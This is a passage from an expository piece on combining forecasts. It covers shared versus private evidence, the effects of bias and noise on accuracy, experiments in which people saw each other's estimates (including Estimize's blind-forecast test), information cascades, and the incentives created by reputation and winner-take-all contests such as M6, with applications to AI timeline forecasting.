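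When an analyst averages the ten forecasts, the private errors partly cancel, but the error in the public report remains because every forecast shares it. The public half contributes 1/4 to the error variance of the average and the private half contributes 1/4 × 1/10, for a total of 0.275. The general formula gives the same answer. Each forecast has an error variance of 0.5 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, so the error variance of the average is 0.5 × [0.5 + 0.5/10] = 0.275.

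If the forecasters instead exchanged their evidence and gave all eleven signals equal weight, the error variance would be 1/11, or about 0.091, which is one-third as much. Averaging their forecasts gives the public report half the weight, when it should get only one-eleventh. If the report indicates 2040 and the private evidence indicates 2030 on average, the average forecast will be 2035, but weighting all eleven signals equally would give about 2031.

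Each of the ten does best individually by using the report, because relying on private evidence alone would double their own error variance from 0.5 to 1. Yet if all ten ignored the report, the average of their forecasts would have an error variance of 0.1 instead of 0.275. Adding more forecasters doesn't solve the problem. With 100 of them, the average forecast still has an error variance of about 0.25, while weighting all 101 signals equally would reduce it to about 0.01.

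In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää (2017) traces this kind of case, where half of each forecaster's information is shared and half is private, to a 1989 paper by the economist Clive Granger. In Satopää's own example, two doctors examine the same patient, one looking only at a scan and the other only at a blood test. Each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90 percent. The average is 90 percent, but someone who had seen both results would be more confident than either doctor.

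How much more confident the combined forecast should be depends on what information the doctors share. Suppose 80 percent of such patients are healthy, so the odds before any test are 4 to 1. Each doctor's result multiplied those odds by 2.25, raising them to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. If the two tests are independent given the patient's true condition, both results together raise the odds to 4 × 2.25 × 2.25, or about 20 to 1, a 95 percent chance. If only half of such patients are healthy, the same calculation gives 99 percent. If both doctors looked at the same scan, the answer is still 90 percent. Both doctors forecast 90 percent in all three cases, so an analyst who sees only the forecasts cannot tell which answer is right.

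One remedy, from Palley and Soll's *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, is to ask people for their own best estimate and their guess at the average of everyone else's, then use the two answers to separate shared information from private information. Analysts can also adjust the pooled probability.

### Exchanging evidence and moving towards the average

Exchanging information helped the ten forecasters because they could see that they had all used the same report, and could therefore give it less weight. If they had exchanged their private evidence but still given the report half the weight, each of their forecasts would have had an error variance of 0.275, the same as the average of their original forecasts.

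Now suppose they exchange only their forecasts, and each moves halfway towards the average. The upward and downward moves cancel out, so the average stays the same, but the spread falls to a quarter of its former size. The error of the pooled forecast therefore does not change, and by the identity, the forecasters' average individual error falls by the same amount as the spread.

| What the ten forecasters do | Expected squared error of each forecaster | Expected spread | Expected squared error of the pooled forecast |
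|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast separately | 0.500 | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| Move halfway to the average | 0.331 | 0.056 | 0.275 |
| Adopt the average | 0.275 | 0 | 0.275 |
| Exchange evidence and weight it equally | 0.091 | 0 | 0.091 |

An outsider who sees only the final forecasts cannot distinguish the last two cases, because both groups agree completely. Yet the expected squared error of one is three times that of the other. Moving towards the average is sensible for a forecaster who has to act on their own forecast, since it reduces their error from 0.5 to 0.275. It does not help a reader who was going to average the forecasts anyway, and it hides how much the forecasters originally disagreed.

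The arithmetic assumes that everyone moves by the same proportion. In practice, some people move further than others, which shifts the average and can make it more or less accurate. Experiments on information exchange have measured this effect.

### Bias, noise and information

Forecasters can therefore fall short in several ways, and averaging helps with some more than others. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that estimates how much bias, noise and lack of information each contribute to a group's errors. Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. Information is variation that is related to the outcome.

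They illustrate this with forecasters who estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Without further information, the correct probability is 25 percent. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 0 after tails and 50 percent after heads, and this variation is information. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time will say 36 percent, which is bias. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first will also say 0 or 50 percent, but this variation is noise. The forecasters' expected Brier scores can be calculated from the definition of the score.

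| Forecaster | Forecast of two heads | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.188 |
| Learns the first toss | 0 or 50% | 0.125 |
| Believes heads has a 60% chance | 36% | 0.200 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first | 0 or 50% | 0.250 |

Averaging greatly reduces error from independent noise but does not reduce a shared bias. If ten forecasters each see a different, unrelated toss, their average will usually be close to 25 percent, with an expected score of 0.194. If all ten share a bias and say 36 percent, their average is also 36 percent and will still score 0.200.

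Averaging uses only part of the information forecasters hold. Suppose ten people forecast whether two fair coin tosses both landed heads. Five know the result of the first toss, and five know the second. Each person's expected squared error is 0.125, and that of their average forecast is 0.094. But when both tosses land heads, all ten say 50 percent, so their average is 50 percent too, even though together they know enough to be certain that the answer is yes. If they shared their results, their error would be 0.

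For real questions, the model represents everything that affects the outcome as a single unobserved number with a variance of 1, and the event happens if this number is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of the number. Bias is the difference between the average reading and the average true number. Information is the covariance between the reading and the true number, which runs from 0 for no knowledge to 1 for complete knowledge. Noise is the variance of the reading minus that covariance. The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them.

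Overconfidence counts mostly as noise in this model, because random variation pushes probabilities too close to 0 or 100 percent. Most of the M6 teams' overconfidence would therefore be noise, the component that averaging reduces most effectively.

### What training, teams and selection improved

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people forecast geopolitical events from 2011 to 2015 in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial on probability and some to online teams whose members could debate each other's forecasts. At the end of each year, it named the top 2 percent "superforecasters" and let them work together the following year. Because the project selected them before they made the forecasts being scored, their scores avoid the hindsight problem that affects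 M6's averages of the leading teams. But comparing superforecasters with other forecasters does not separate the effect of selecting good forecasters from the effect of letting them work together.

The analysis covered yes-or-no questions and used forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. The last three columns of the table show the model's estimate of how much each component lowered the comparison group's expected Brier score. These estimates do not add up exactly to the change in the actual scores.

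| Change | Actual Brier score | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of ordinary trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

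Noise reduction was the largest component every time. This was unexpected for training, which the project had designed to correct biases such as neglect of base rates. The paper suggests that the tutorial may have mainly taught people to translate vague hunches into numbers more consistently. It also revises the popular picture of superforecasters as people who notice clues that others miss, since most of their advantage seems to come from making fewer random errors.

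Working in teams improved forecasts in all three respects, and it was the only one of the three changes that, according to the model, almost certainly reduced bias. The project had told team members to question one another and to beware of groupthink, so the result may not apply to groups that talk without such instructions.

These gains are for individual forecasters, and a pooled forecast may not improve as much. Averaging already removes independent noise, so training that mainly reduces noise may add little to the average of a large group. Gains from less bias and more information are more likely to carry over to the average. They accounted for 9.8 of the 17.9 percentage points of improvement among trained people who joined teams. Some of the rest may have come from team members moving towards each other's forecasts. As with the ten forecasters, this would have made them more accurate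 individually without improving the average.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, used the same tournament data to study averaging. Averaging the probabilities of untrained people who worked alone improved their expected Brier score by about 0.05. Lower noise improved the score by about 0.07, while greater bias and lost information worsened it by about 0.02. Increasing the crowd from 5 people to 75 helped only slightly, as one would expect if their errors were correlated. In crowds of ten, averaging gained less from reducing noise when more members came from the same team, because team members' forecasts were less noisy to begin with.

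These estimates depend on the model's assumptions that all members of a group have the same expected bias, noise and information, and that these are the same for every question. The model recovered the right values in simulations, including some that broke its assumptions, but Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they label noise could be systematic error that the model fails to capture. Noise in this sense can also be correlated between forecasters, in which case averaging would remove only part of it.

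The model also needs many questions with known answers. For a single event, Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias "difficult, arguably impossible". No one can therefore tell from a survey of AI timelines alone how much of the disagreement is noise and how much comes from different information, or whether the respondents share a bias. Shorter-term questions, such as LEAP's on METR's time horizons, could eventually provide enough scored forecasts for such an analysis, but it would cover only errors in forecasts for the next year or so.

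## What happens when forecasters see one another's forecasts

If everyone in a group moves the same proportion of the way towards the average, the average stays where it was. In real groups, though, some people hardly move, others defer immediately, and late forecasters may have seen all the earlier forecasts. Experiments in which people see each other's answers have therefore had conflicting results. Individuals usually become more accurate, but the pooled answer has improved in some experiments, worsened in others and barely changed in the rest.

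### Agreement without much improvement

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment in which the pooled answer barely changed. 144 students in Zurich answered six questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders registered in 2006. They sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, every member's answer for another two, and nothing for the rest. They earned money for answers within 40 percent of the truth, and more for closer ones, so they gained nothing just by agreeing with one another.

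When the students could see other people's answers, the spread of answers shrank sharply, but the error of the group's pooled answer did not fall significantly. Since the squared error of an average equals the average squared error minus the spread, the students must have become more accurate on average. Becker (2018) reports in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that a reanalysis of the data confirmed this.

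The main harm was that the group appeared more reliable than it was. The students became more confident, although their pooled answer was little better than before. The truth also lay nearer the edge of their range of answers. Someone working outwards from the middle answers had to include about two more than before, one on each side, to reach a range that contained the truth. An official who consulted such a group of 12 might have taken their confidence and broad agreement as evidence that they were right.

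The evidence that the pooled answer did not improve is weaker than the evidence that the students converged. Lorenz and colleagues had only 24 sets of group answers for each condition, and Becker calculates that this was too few to detect a gain of the expected size.

The result also depends on how one pools the answers. Some students were wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the ordinary average of the first answers for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the truth was 184. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers and gives huge guesses less influence. For Switzerland's population density, it was 132. But they showed students the ordinary average. On all six questions, the ordinary average of the first answers was too high and the geometric mean too low, so seeing the ordinary average tended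 to pull the geometric mean towards the truth. The group error fell slightly, but with other questions the same pull could have increased it.

### Estimize: better forecasters, worse consensus

The students all answered at the same time. On many forecasting sites, people instead forecast one after another and can see the average so far, which gives the earliest forecasts extra influence.

Suppose ten people each have one piece of private evidence, with independent errors of variance 1. The first person reports that evidence as a forecast. Each later person sees the consensus, which is the average of all earlier forecasts, and reports the average of that consensus and their own evidence. The first person's evidence therefore makes up half of the second forecast and three-quarters of the average of the first two forecasts. After ten forecasts, the first person's evidence accounts for 35 percent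 of the consensus, while the tenth person's accounts for only 5 percent.

Each person after the first becomes more accurate by borrowing from the others, and the average error variance of the ten forecasts falls from 1 to 0.42. But the error variance of the consensus rises from 0.10 to 0.17, because the consensus depends heavily on one person's evidence.

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, looked for this pattern on Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. The site averages the forecasts into a consensus. Until November 2015, each company's page showed the current consensus and other users' forecasts. Estimize gave Da and Huang a log of users' page views, so they could tell who had looked at a company's page for more than five seconds before forecasting. Their main sample covered 2,147 earnings announcements between March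 2012 and March 2015, with 38,115 forecasts from 2,516 users, about a third of them finance professionals.

Users who chose to look at others' forecasts may have differed from those who did not, perhaps because they had less evidence of their own. Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen visitors until they had entered their own. It then restored the full page and let them revise. Da and Huang paired each initial "blind" forecast with the one entered closest to it in time by a user who could see everything.

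| Comparison | Announcements | More accurate individually | More accurate consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who looked and users who did not | 2,127 | Those who looked, in 54% | Those who did not look, in 59% |
| Users who could look and randomly chosen blind users | 103 | Those who could look, by about 0.2 cents a share | Blind users, in 62 of 103 |
| The same blind users before and after seeing the page | 13 | After, in 10 of 13 | Before, in 10 of 13, with one tie |

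In every row, seeing other forecasts made individuals more accurate but usually made the consensus less accurate, because the forecasts became less spread out and this hurt the consensus more than the gain in individual accuracy helped it. In the 104 revisions that Da and Huang analyzed, users moved about halfway to the displayed consensus on average.

The randomised comparison is more convincing than the first. In the first, only 36 percent of the forecasts for a typical announcement came from users who had looked at others' forecasts, so the average for users who had not looked usually included more forecasts, which is an advantage in itself. The randomised comparison removes that advantage by using equal numbers of blind and ordinary forecasts. If the two kinds were equally good and the companies' results were independent, the blind consensus would win 62 or more of 103 contests only about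 2 percent of the time. That is fairly strong evidence that hiding the forecasts helped.

The blind consensus was closer for ten of the 13 companies in the last row, but most of the margins were tiny. For Apple, the margin was a hundredth of a cent. The ten wins add up to about 3.2 cents a share, and so do the two losses, nearly all of it from the drug company Gilead. Seeing the page made the consensus worse for most of these companies but barely changed the average size of the error.

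Overconfidence was useful on Estimize. Da and Huang's estimates imply that users who had not looked at the page gave their own evidence about 1.7 times the weight that would have minimised their errors, compared with about 1.2 times for users who had looked. This made the first group's forecasts less accurate, but it brought more of their private evidence into the consensus. In M6, overconfidence made teams' forecasts too extreme and had no such obvious benefit.

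The users whose forecasts other people viewed most were no more accurate than the rest, but the consensus tended to move toward their forecasts. Early mistakes also lasted longer when more of the later forecasters had looked at the page.

The experiments persuaded Estimize to change its site, and since November 2015 it has hidden other users' forecasts until a visitor has entered one. In the following year, its consensus was more accurate than that of Wall Street analysts 64 percent of the time, up from 57 percent for the same 1,641 stocks before the experiments. Something else that changed between the two periods, such as who used the site, may have caused the increase. For stocks with more than 30 forecasts, the increase was smaller, from 62 to 67 percent, and could have been due to chance.

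M6 resembled Estimize as it was after this change. Its teams worked to common deadlines and could not see each other's forecasts, so their average forecast did not give extra weight to whoever submitted first.

### Who moves the group

Seeing one another's forecasts can also make the pooled forecast more accurate, if the people who know least revise theirs the most. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 100 and 160, for an average of 130. If each moves halfway towards the other's guess, the average is still 130. But if the first person moves only a tenth of the way, to 106, and the second moves halfway, to 130, the average falls to 118.

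Becker describes an experiment with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in which this happened. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. In 13 groups of 40, everyone was connected to the same number of other members. Each person first answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of their connections and revised their own. Another 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

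In the connected groups, the spread of answers fell by 43 percent, the average individual's error by 23 percent and the error of the group's mean by 10 percent. Among people who revised alone, the average individual's error fell by only 3 percent, and the error of the group's mean did not fall significantly. People whose first answers were more accurate made smaller revisions, even when Becker controlled for how far those answers were from their neighbours' average. Groups in which this tendency was stronger improved more.

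In 13 other groups of 40 people, the experimenters gave one randomly chosen person far more connections than anyone else. The error of the group's mean fell by 43 percent when that person's first answer was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose by 19 percent when it was on the other side.

One member can come to dominate a conversation even when no experimenter arranges it. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, compared conversation with the exchange of numbers alone. They randomly assigned 4,000 people to 200 groups of 20. Half of the groups spent three minutes in a chat room. In the other half, members saw each other's answers and revised their own four times without talking. Neither format had a clear overall effect on accuracy. The mean became more accurate in 54 percent of the chat groups and 45 percent of the groups that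 exchanged numbers, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from 50 percent.

The effect of chat depended on whether most of a group's first answers were on the same side of their mean as the true answer. Suppose five people guess 60, 70, 80, 90 and 300, for a mean of 120. If the true answer is 100, four of the five are on the same side of the mean as the true answer, so whoever talks most will probably pull the mean toward it. If the true answer is 150, only one person is on that side, and the most talkative member will probably make the mean worse. In the experiment, chat improved the mean in 69 percent of groups where most members started on the same side as the true answer, but in only 40 percent of groups where most started on the other side.

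The most talkative member's first answer also helped to predict whether a group would improve, probably because people who write more in a chat have more influence. But talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones, if at all. This is an important difference from the earlier experiment, where people who were reluctant to revise their answers tended to be more accurate.

These results explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies. Researchers would have found that discussion helps if they happened to choose questions on which most people's initial estimates were on the same side of the mean as the truth. The results are less useful for planning a discussion, because nobody can tell which side that is until the answer is known.

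Exchanging numbers reliably improved the mean in Becker's earlier experiment but not in the later one. Groups in the later experiment still tended to improve when their more accurate members revised less, and to get worse when their less accurate members did. Becker and colleagues do not know why the more accurate members did not revise less overall, though they suggest that some of their questions may have broken the link between confidence and accuracy. An organiser therefore cannot assume that the people who revise least are the most accurate.

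Feedback on accuracy can teach a group whom to follow. In the simulations in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, averaging did better than discussion when members had similar skill. When skill varied, discussion eventually did better because members learned whom to follow. People who forecast corporate earnings find out within months how accurate they were. A group debating when human-level AI will arrive may have to choose whom to follow by reputation or eloquence, without a record of accuracy on that kind of question.

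### Exchanging reasons

Someone who sees only a number cannot tell whether it comes from good evidence or a guess, but can judge that after hearing the argument behind it. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports how discussion affected the answers of 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in September 2015. They answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower.

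Everyone first wrote down answers to eight questions alone, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

Navajas and colleagues had complete data from 1,400 people in 280 groups of five. The average of the agreed answers from four groups, or 20 people, had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers, which people gave before discussion. This is possible because averaging more people's answers does not remove a bias they share, and the agreed answers were less biased than the averages of the members' first answers.

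A second chance to think does not explain the gain. Averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3 percent on the four questions that the groups had not discussed.

Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups. Pooling answers from separate groups therefore worked better than pooling answers from people who had talked together. Five revised answers from five different groups, pooled together, had a smaller average error than the pool of all the first answers in the auditorium. If a persuasive member misled one group, the mistake stayed in that group and the other groups could offset it.

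The groups seem to have done more than combine their members' first answers. Navajas and colleagues applied seven formulas to those answers, including taking the median and following the most confident person, and none was as accurate as the groups' actual answers. In a repeat of the experiment, 100 students rated sharing arguments and reasoning together as the biggest influence on their agreed answers, at 7.7 out of 10. These ratings are only the students' own account, but they are consistent with the formulas' lower accuracy.

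The size of the gain may not carry over to other questions. The groups discussed only four questions, and the paper's very small p-values come from resampling the same people's answers to those four, so they are weak evidence about how much discussion would help on others. General-knowledge questions also suit discussion unusually well. Someone who remembers the height of a nearby tower can give the others a useful comparison that they immediately recognize as relevant. Arguments about events that have never happened are harder to check.

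The Good Judgment Project tested how discussion affects forecasts of real events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports on two years of the project, in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. In the figures from Satopää and colleagues, people randomly assigned to teams were more accurate than those assigned to work alone.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that teamwork improved accuracy, as did training in probability and grouping the best forecasters together. Team members shared information and explained their reasoning, but they did not have to agree on a forecast. Mellers told Medical Xpress (2015) that they each submitted their own anonymously. An unconvinced member could therefore keep a different forecast without having to defend it, and the project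 could still pool the team's differing forecasts.

Unlike people working alone, team members read news that others had found, heard arguments, and may have worked harder because teammates were relying on them. The comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from any one of these differences. The scores are also for individual forecasts, which can improve while the consensus gets worse, as happened on Estimize.

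### Recording a private answer first

In several of these experiments, everyone wrote down an answer before hearing from anyone else. The Delphi method makes this a formal procedure in which an organiser collects private answers, shows the group a summary, sometimes with the reasons, and invites everyone to revise. The process usually runs for several rounds without the participants meeting. Becker and colleagues' number-exchange groups used a simpler version without reasons.

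The evidence on whether such rounds improve the pooled answer is mixed. Becker and colleagues reanalyzed three earlier experiments in which people exchanged only numbers, including the one by Lorenz and colleagues, and found that the mean had improved in 61 percent of cases. In their own experiment, it improved in 45 percent. Becker also describes a 1973 study in which groups did better after discussion than people working alone. But the people working alone answered only once, so the groups may have done better simply because they answered again.

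A more dependable benefit of a private first round is that the organiser keeps the original answers. Suppose ten people's first dates for an AI milestone average 2040, and their dates after a discussion average 2034. With both sets of answers, the organiser can see whether most people moved a few years earlier, or whether two moved much earlier, towards the earliest forecast, while the rest stayed put. The organiser can also publish both averages and, once the milestone arrives, check which was closer.

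Forecasters are not fully independent even when they cannot see one another's forecasts. Estimize's blind page still displayed the Wall Street consensus, so its users had at least one number in common. *Forecasting foreign exchange rates as group experiment* (Horaguchi, 2022) studied 3,657 Japanese student teams that forecast the yen's exchange rate for the end of May and, after learning the actual May figure, for the end of June. The June forecasts were closer together and less accurate than the May forecasts. June may have been harder to forecast, so this is weak evidence that the May figure misled the teams, but it suggests that a prominent public number can draw forecasts together even when forecasters cannot see one another's.

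Metaculus, where volunteers forecast the arrival of AGI and other events, has usually hidden the community's forecast for a short time after a question opens, to stop the first few entries from anchoring the rest. After that, anyone can see it before forecasting. Questions about AGI stay open for years, so most of their forecasts come from people who could already see the community's forecast, as users of Estimize could before November 2015.

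Nobody appears to have published a test of whether Metaculus users follow the displayed community forecast on AI questions. Users who forecast similar dates may have copied the community forecast, but they may also have read the same news. When the community forecast shifts after a new AI model comes out, users may be responding to the model, to each other or to both.

Metaculus could measure how much seeing the community's forecast changes users' own forecasts without waiting for AGI to arrive. It could ask randomly chosen users for a date before showing them the community's forecast, let them revise it, and measure how far they moved, as Da and Huang did with earnings forecasts. This would not show whether the revised dates were more accurate, but it would show how much of the agreement among users existed before they saw the community's forecast. Readers could also compare the average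 of the first dates with the displayed forecast.

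## Why forecasters copy the consensus or avoid it

Metaculus users who move towards the displayed community forecast may think that other users know something they do not. But people also consider how others will judge their forecasts. An economist who fears ridicule may stay close to the consensus, while one who wants to win a prize may move away from it. These motives affect how much of each person's private evidence reaches the pooled forecast.

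### Information cascades

Suppose people predict, one after another, whether a company will meet its sales target. At the start, it is equally likely to meet the target or miss it. Each person has one private clue, which points to the right answer two-thirds of the time, and announces only "yes" or "no". Everyone hears the earlier announcements but doesn't know the clues behind them.

The first two people have clues that favour yes, and both say yes. The third person's clue favours no. If people follow their own clue whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the third person can infer that both earlier clues favoured yes. Two clues against one make yes the better answer, with odds of 2 to 1, so the third person says yes too. They would have said yes whatever their own clue was, so the fourth person learns nothing from the third person's answer and is in the same position as the third person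 was. Everyone from the third person onwards says yes, even if all their clues favour no.

Economists call this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee described it in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper. Although everyone in the sequence acts sensibly, the group in this example settles on the wrong answer one time in five. A person relying on a single clue would be wrong one time in three, but the majority of 100 people voting by their own clues would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. In the extreme case, Da and Huang note, the consensus is no more accurate than the first forecast in the sequence.

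Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the idea in a laboratory in 1997. The experimenters picked one of two urns, and participants earned money for correctly guessing which one. One urn held two balls of one kind and one of another, and the other urn held the reverse. In turn, each participant privately saw one ball drawn from the chosen urn and then announced a guess. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

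A cascade is much less likely if people announce probabilities. In the sales example, the first person would say 67 percent and the second 80 percent. The third would say 67 percent with an unfavourable clue and 89 percent with a favourable one, so the fourth person could tell which clue the third had received. The tenth forecast could then reflect all ten clues.

This works only if people know how reliable each other's information is and revise their forecasts correctly. Estimize users published exact figures, but their consensus still became less accurate when they could see each other's. Giving reasons helps because later forecasters can see when two people relied on the same report and avoid counting it twice. By the same logic, a researcher who gives a probability for each year and explains it tells later forecasters more than one who says only that human-level AI is close.

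### Protecting a reputation

People in a cascade follow others to be right, but forecasters concerned about their reputation may stay near the expected answer even when they believe another is more accurate. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows how this can happen when clients use forecasts to judge who is well informed.

Suppose public information suggests that the economy will grow by 2 percent, while an economist's equally reliable private evidence suggests 4 percent. The best forecast is then 3 percent. Clients who trust the economist to be honest will infer from this forecast that the private evidence pointed to 4 percent. But the economist expects growth of 3 percent, so that evidence will probably turn out to look a point too high. If the economist forecasts 2.5 percent instead, clients will infer that the private evidence pointed to 3 percent,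 which is the economist's best guess at actual growth. The economist can therefore expect to look better informed by forecasting 2.5 percent, even though 3 percent is the better forecast.

The trick works only if clients don't expect it. Otherwise they will correct for it, and the economist will have a reason to change the forecast again. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that in any stable outcome the economist must hold back some information. In the simplest such outcome, the economist says only whether growth will be above or below the public estimate. If the public estimate and the private evidence each have a typical error of one percentage point, clients will take "above" to mean growth of about 2.6 percent, whether the evidence pointed to 2.1 percent or to 4. The forecasts no longer lean towards the public estimate, but they contain less information than honest ones.

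The incentive to stay close to the consensus disappears if clients commit in advance to judging forecasters only by the size of their errors, as a scored tournament does. It can also reverse for forecasters who know they are unusually good. They have a reason to exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus, because well-informed people's estimates tend to lie further from it. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a finding that older economic forecasters deviate more from the consensus, which would fit this explanation, though older forecasters may also have less to lose.

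### Contests with one winner

A contest that rewards only the most accurate forecaster gives everyone a reason to differ from the others. Most honest forecasts will be fairly close to the public estimate of 2 percent, so anyone who forecasts a number in that range has many rivals. The economist can move slightly further away with very little loss in the chance of being right, and will face noticeably less competition.

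Ottaviani and Sørensen work out how far contestants will go when there are very many of them. Let τ be the precision of the private evidence, meaning 1 divided by its error variance, and ν the precision of the public information. An honest forecaster gives the private evidence a weight of τ/(τ + ν). In the contest, the weight is:

w = [√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ] / 2ν

If the two are equally precise, the weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.62, and the economist forecasts 3.24 percent instead of 3.

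This makes individual forecasts worse but can make their average better. If both error variances are 1 and n forecasters each give their private evidence a weight of w, the expected squared error of their average is (1 − w)² + w²/n. For ten honest forecasters this is 0.275, the same as for the ten forecasters in the earlier example who had all read one public report.

| What forecasters do | Weight on private evidence | Forecast in the example | Expected squared error of one forecaster | Expected squared error of a very large group's average |
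|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shade their forecasts to impress trusting clients | 0.25 | 2.5% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Report honestly | 0.50 | 3.0% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Compete for a single prize | 0.62 | 3.24% | 0.53 | 0.15 |

As with those ten forecasters, averaging honest forecasts gives the public information too much weight, and exaggerating the private evidence partly corrects this. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013) analyze a contest in which each forecaster has one public and one private piece of information. They prove that the average of the contestants' exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of their honest forecasts would be. Peker (2022) proposes creating the same effect deliberately by mixing experts with non-experts and paying the experts for the accuracy of the group's average instead of the accuracy of their own forecasts.

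These results depend on forecasters having private evidence to exaggerate. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, contestants who know almost nothing beyond the public information still spread their forecasts across the whole range of plausible outcomes. A reader could easily mistake that spread for a sign that the contestants have different evidence.

Contests also discourage forecasters from sharing information, since any evidence they share may help a rival. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that some scoring rules even reward people for convincing other forecasters of something false. A contest may therefore improve the average of separate forecasts while making forecasters less likely to learn from one another.

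Financial analysts appear to exaggerate their differences from the consensus more than they herd. A forecast above the consensus will tend to be too low if analysts herd, because they have moved it toward the consensus, and too high if they exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that the studies with the best controls for public information find exaggeration in forecasts of company earnings. Competition may still be useful, since Jin (2024), in *Does Competition Improve Information Quality*, estimates that rewarding analysts for being more accurate than their peers reduces their errors overall by restraining their optimism, although it makes their forecasts noisier.

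The same temptation exists with probabilities. Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 70 percent chance. If one reports 70 percent, the other can report 80 percent and score better whenever the event happens, which is 70 percent of the time. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows more generally that someone who wants to beat a rival should usually report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe.

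Organisers cannot easily avoid this by spreading the prizes more widely. Sempere (2020) observes in *Incentive problems with current forecasting competitions* that contestants may just enter the community median instead of doing their own research if the rewards are too even, but have a reason to exaggerate their forecasts if too much goes to the top few.

### M6's investment contest

M6 shows how much contestants can gain by departing from the consensus. In its investment contest, teams could bet that an asset's price would rise (a long position) or fall (a short position). The organisers gave prizes for the five best risk-adjusted returns over the year and the three best in each quarter.

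Staněk tested whether the teams' risk-adjusted returns differed by more than luck would explain. If every team had the same expected result, differences at least as large as those in M6 would arise about 93 percent of the time (p = 0.926). When Staněk simulated 163 teams that picked positions at random, the score needed to reach the top 1 percent averaged 29.8, compared with 26.2 in the real contest.

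A year is too short to reveal most differences in skill, so this does not show that the teams were equally skilled. In Staněk's simulation, a team with almost twice the market's usual risk-adjusted return reached the top ten only 15 percent of the time.

Schneider and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that no team's average return differed from what the movements of the S&P 500 would explain (p < 0.0001). This does not necessarily contradict Staněk, who tested a different question, and it is weak evidence of skill. In tests of individual teams, only five of the 163 had returns significantly different from what the market explained, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance, and four of the five did worse. Tests on so many teams over one year can also mislead. Staněk found that the standard version of a related test reported differences every time among 163 simulated teams of equal ability,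 and had to recalibrate it.

Since luck had so much influence, a team could improve its chances of winning without improving its investments. About 75 percent of the positions in M6 were long, so most teams' returns rose and fell together. Staněk calculated the best strategy for a team that cares only about finishing first. The team begins with mostly short positions to set itself apart from the other teams. If it takes the lead, it switches to mostly long positions so that rivals who gain from a rising market cannot overtake it. If it falls far behind, it takes more short positions because it needs an unusual result to win.

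In a simulated market, this strategy finished first 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for an ordinary entry. The strategy had a negative expected return, yet it won more often than the team with almost twice the market's return, which finished first 1.5 percent of the time. When Staněk resampled the real M6 returns and portfolios, the strategy won 5.9 percent of the time and an ordinary entry 0.6 percent. The higher figure is probably due in part to that year's weak market, which favoured short positions. In both cases, the strategy also finished near the bottom unusually often.

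The real rankings followed this pattern. Only one of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year went to a team with an above-median share of long positions. The teams at the bottom also tended to hold fewer long positions than those in the middle. A falling market cannot fully explain this, because teams with fewer long positions still took four of the top five places in the last quarter, when an equal holding of all 100 assets did well.

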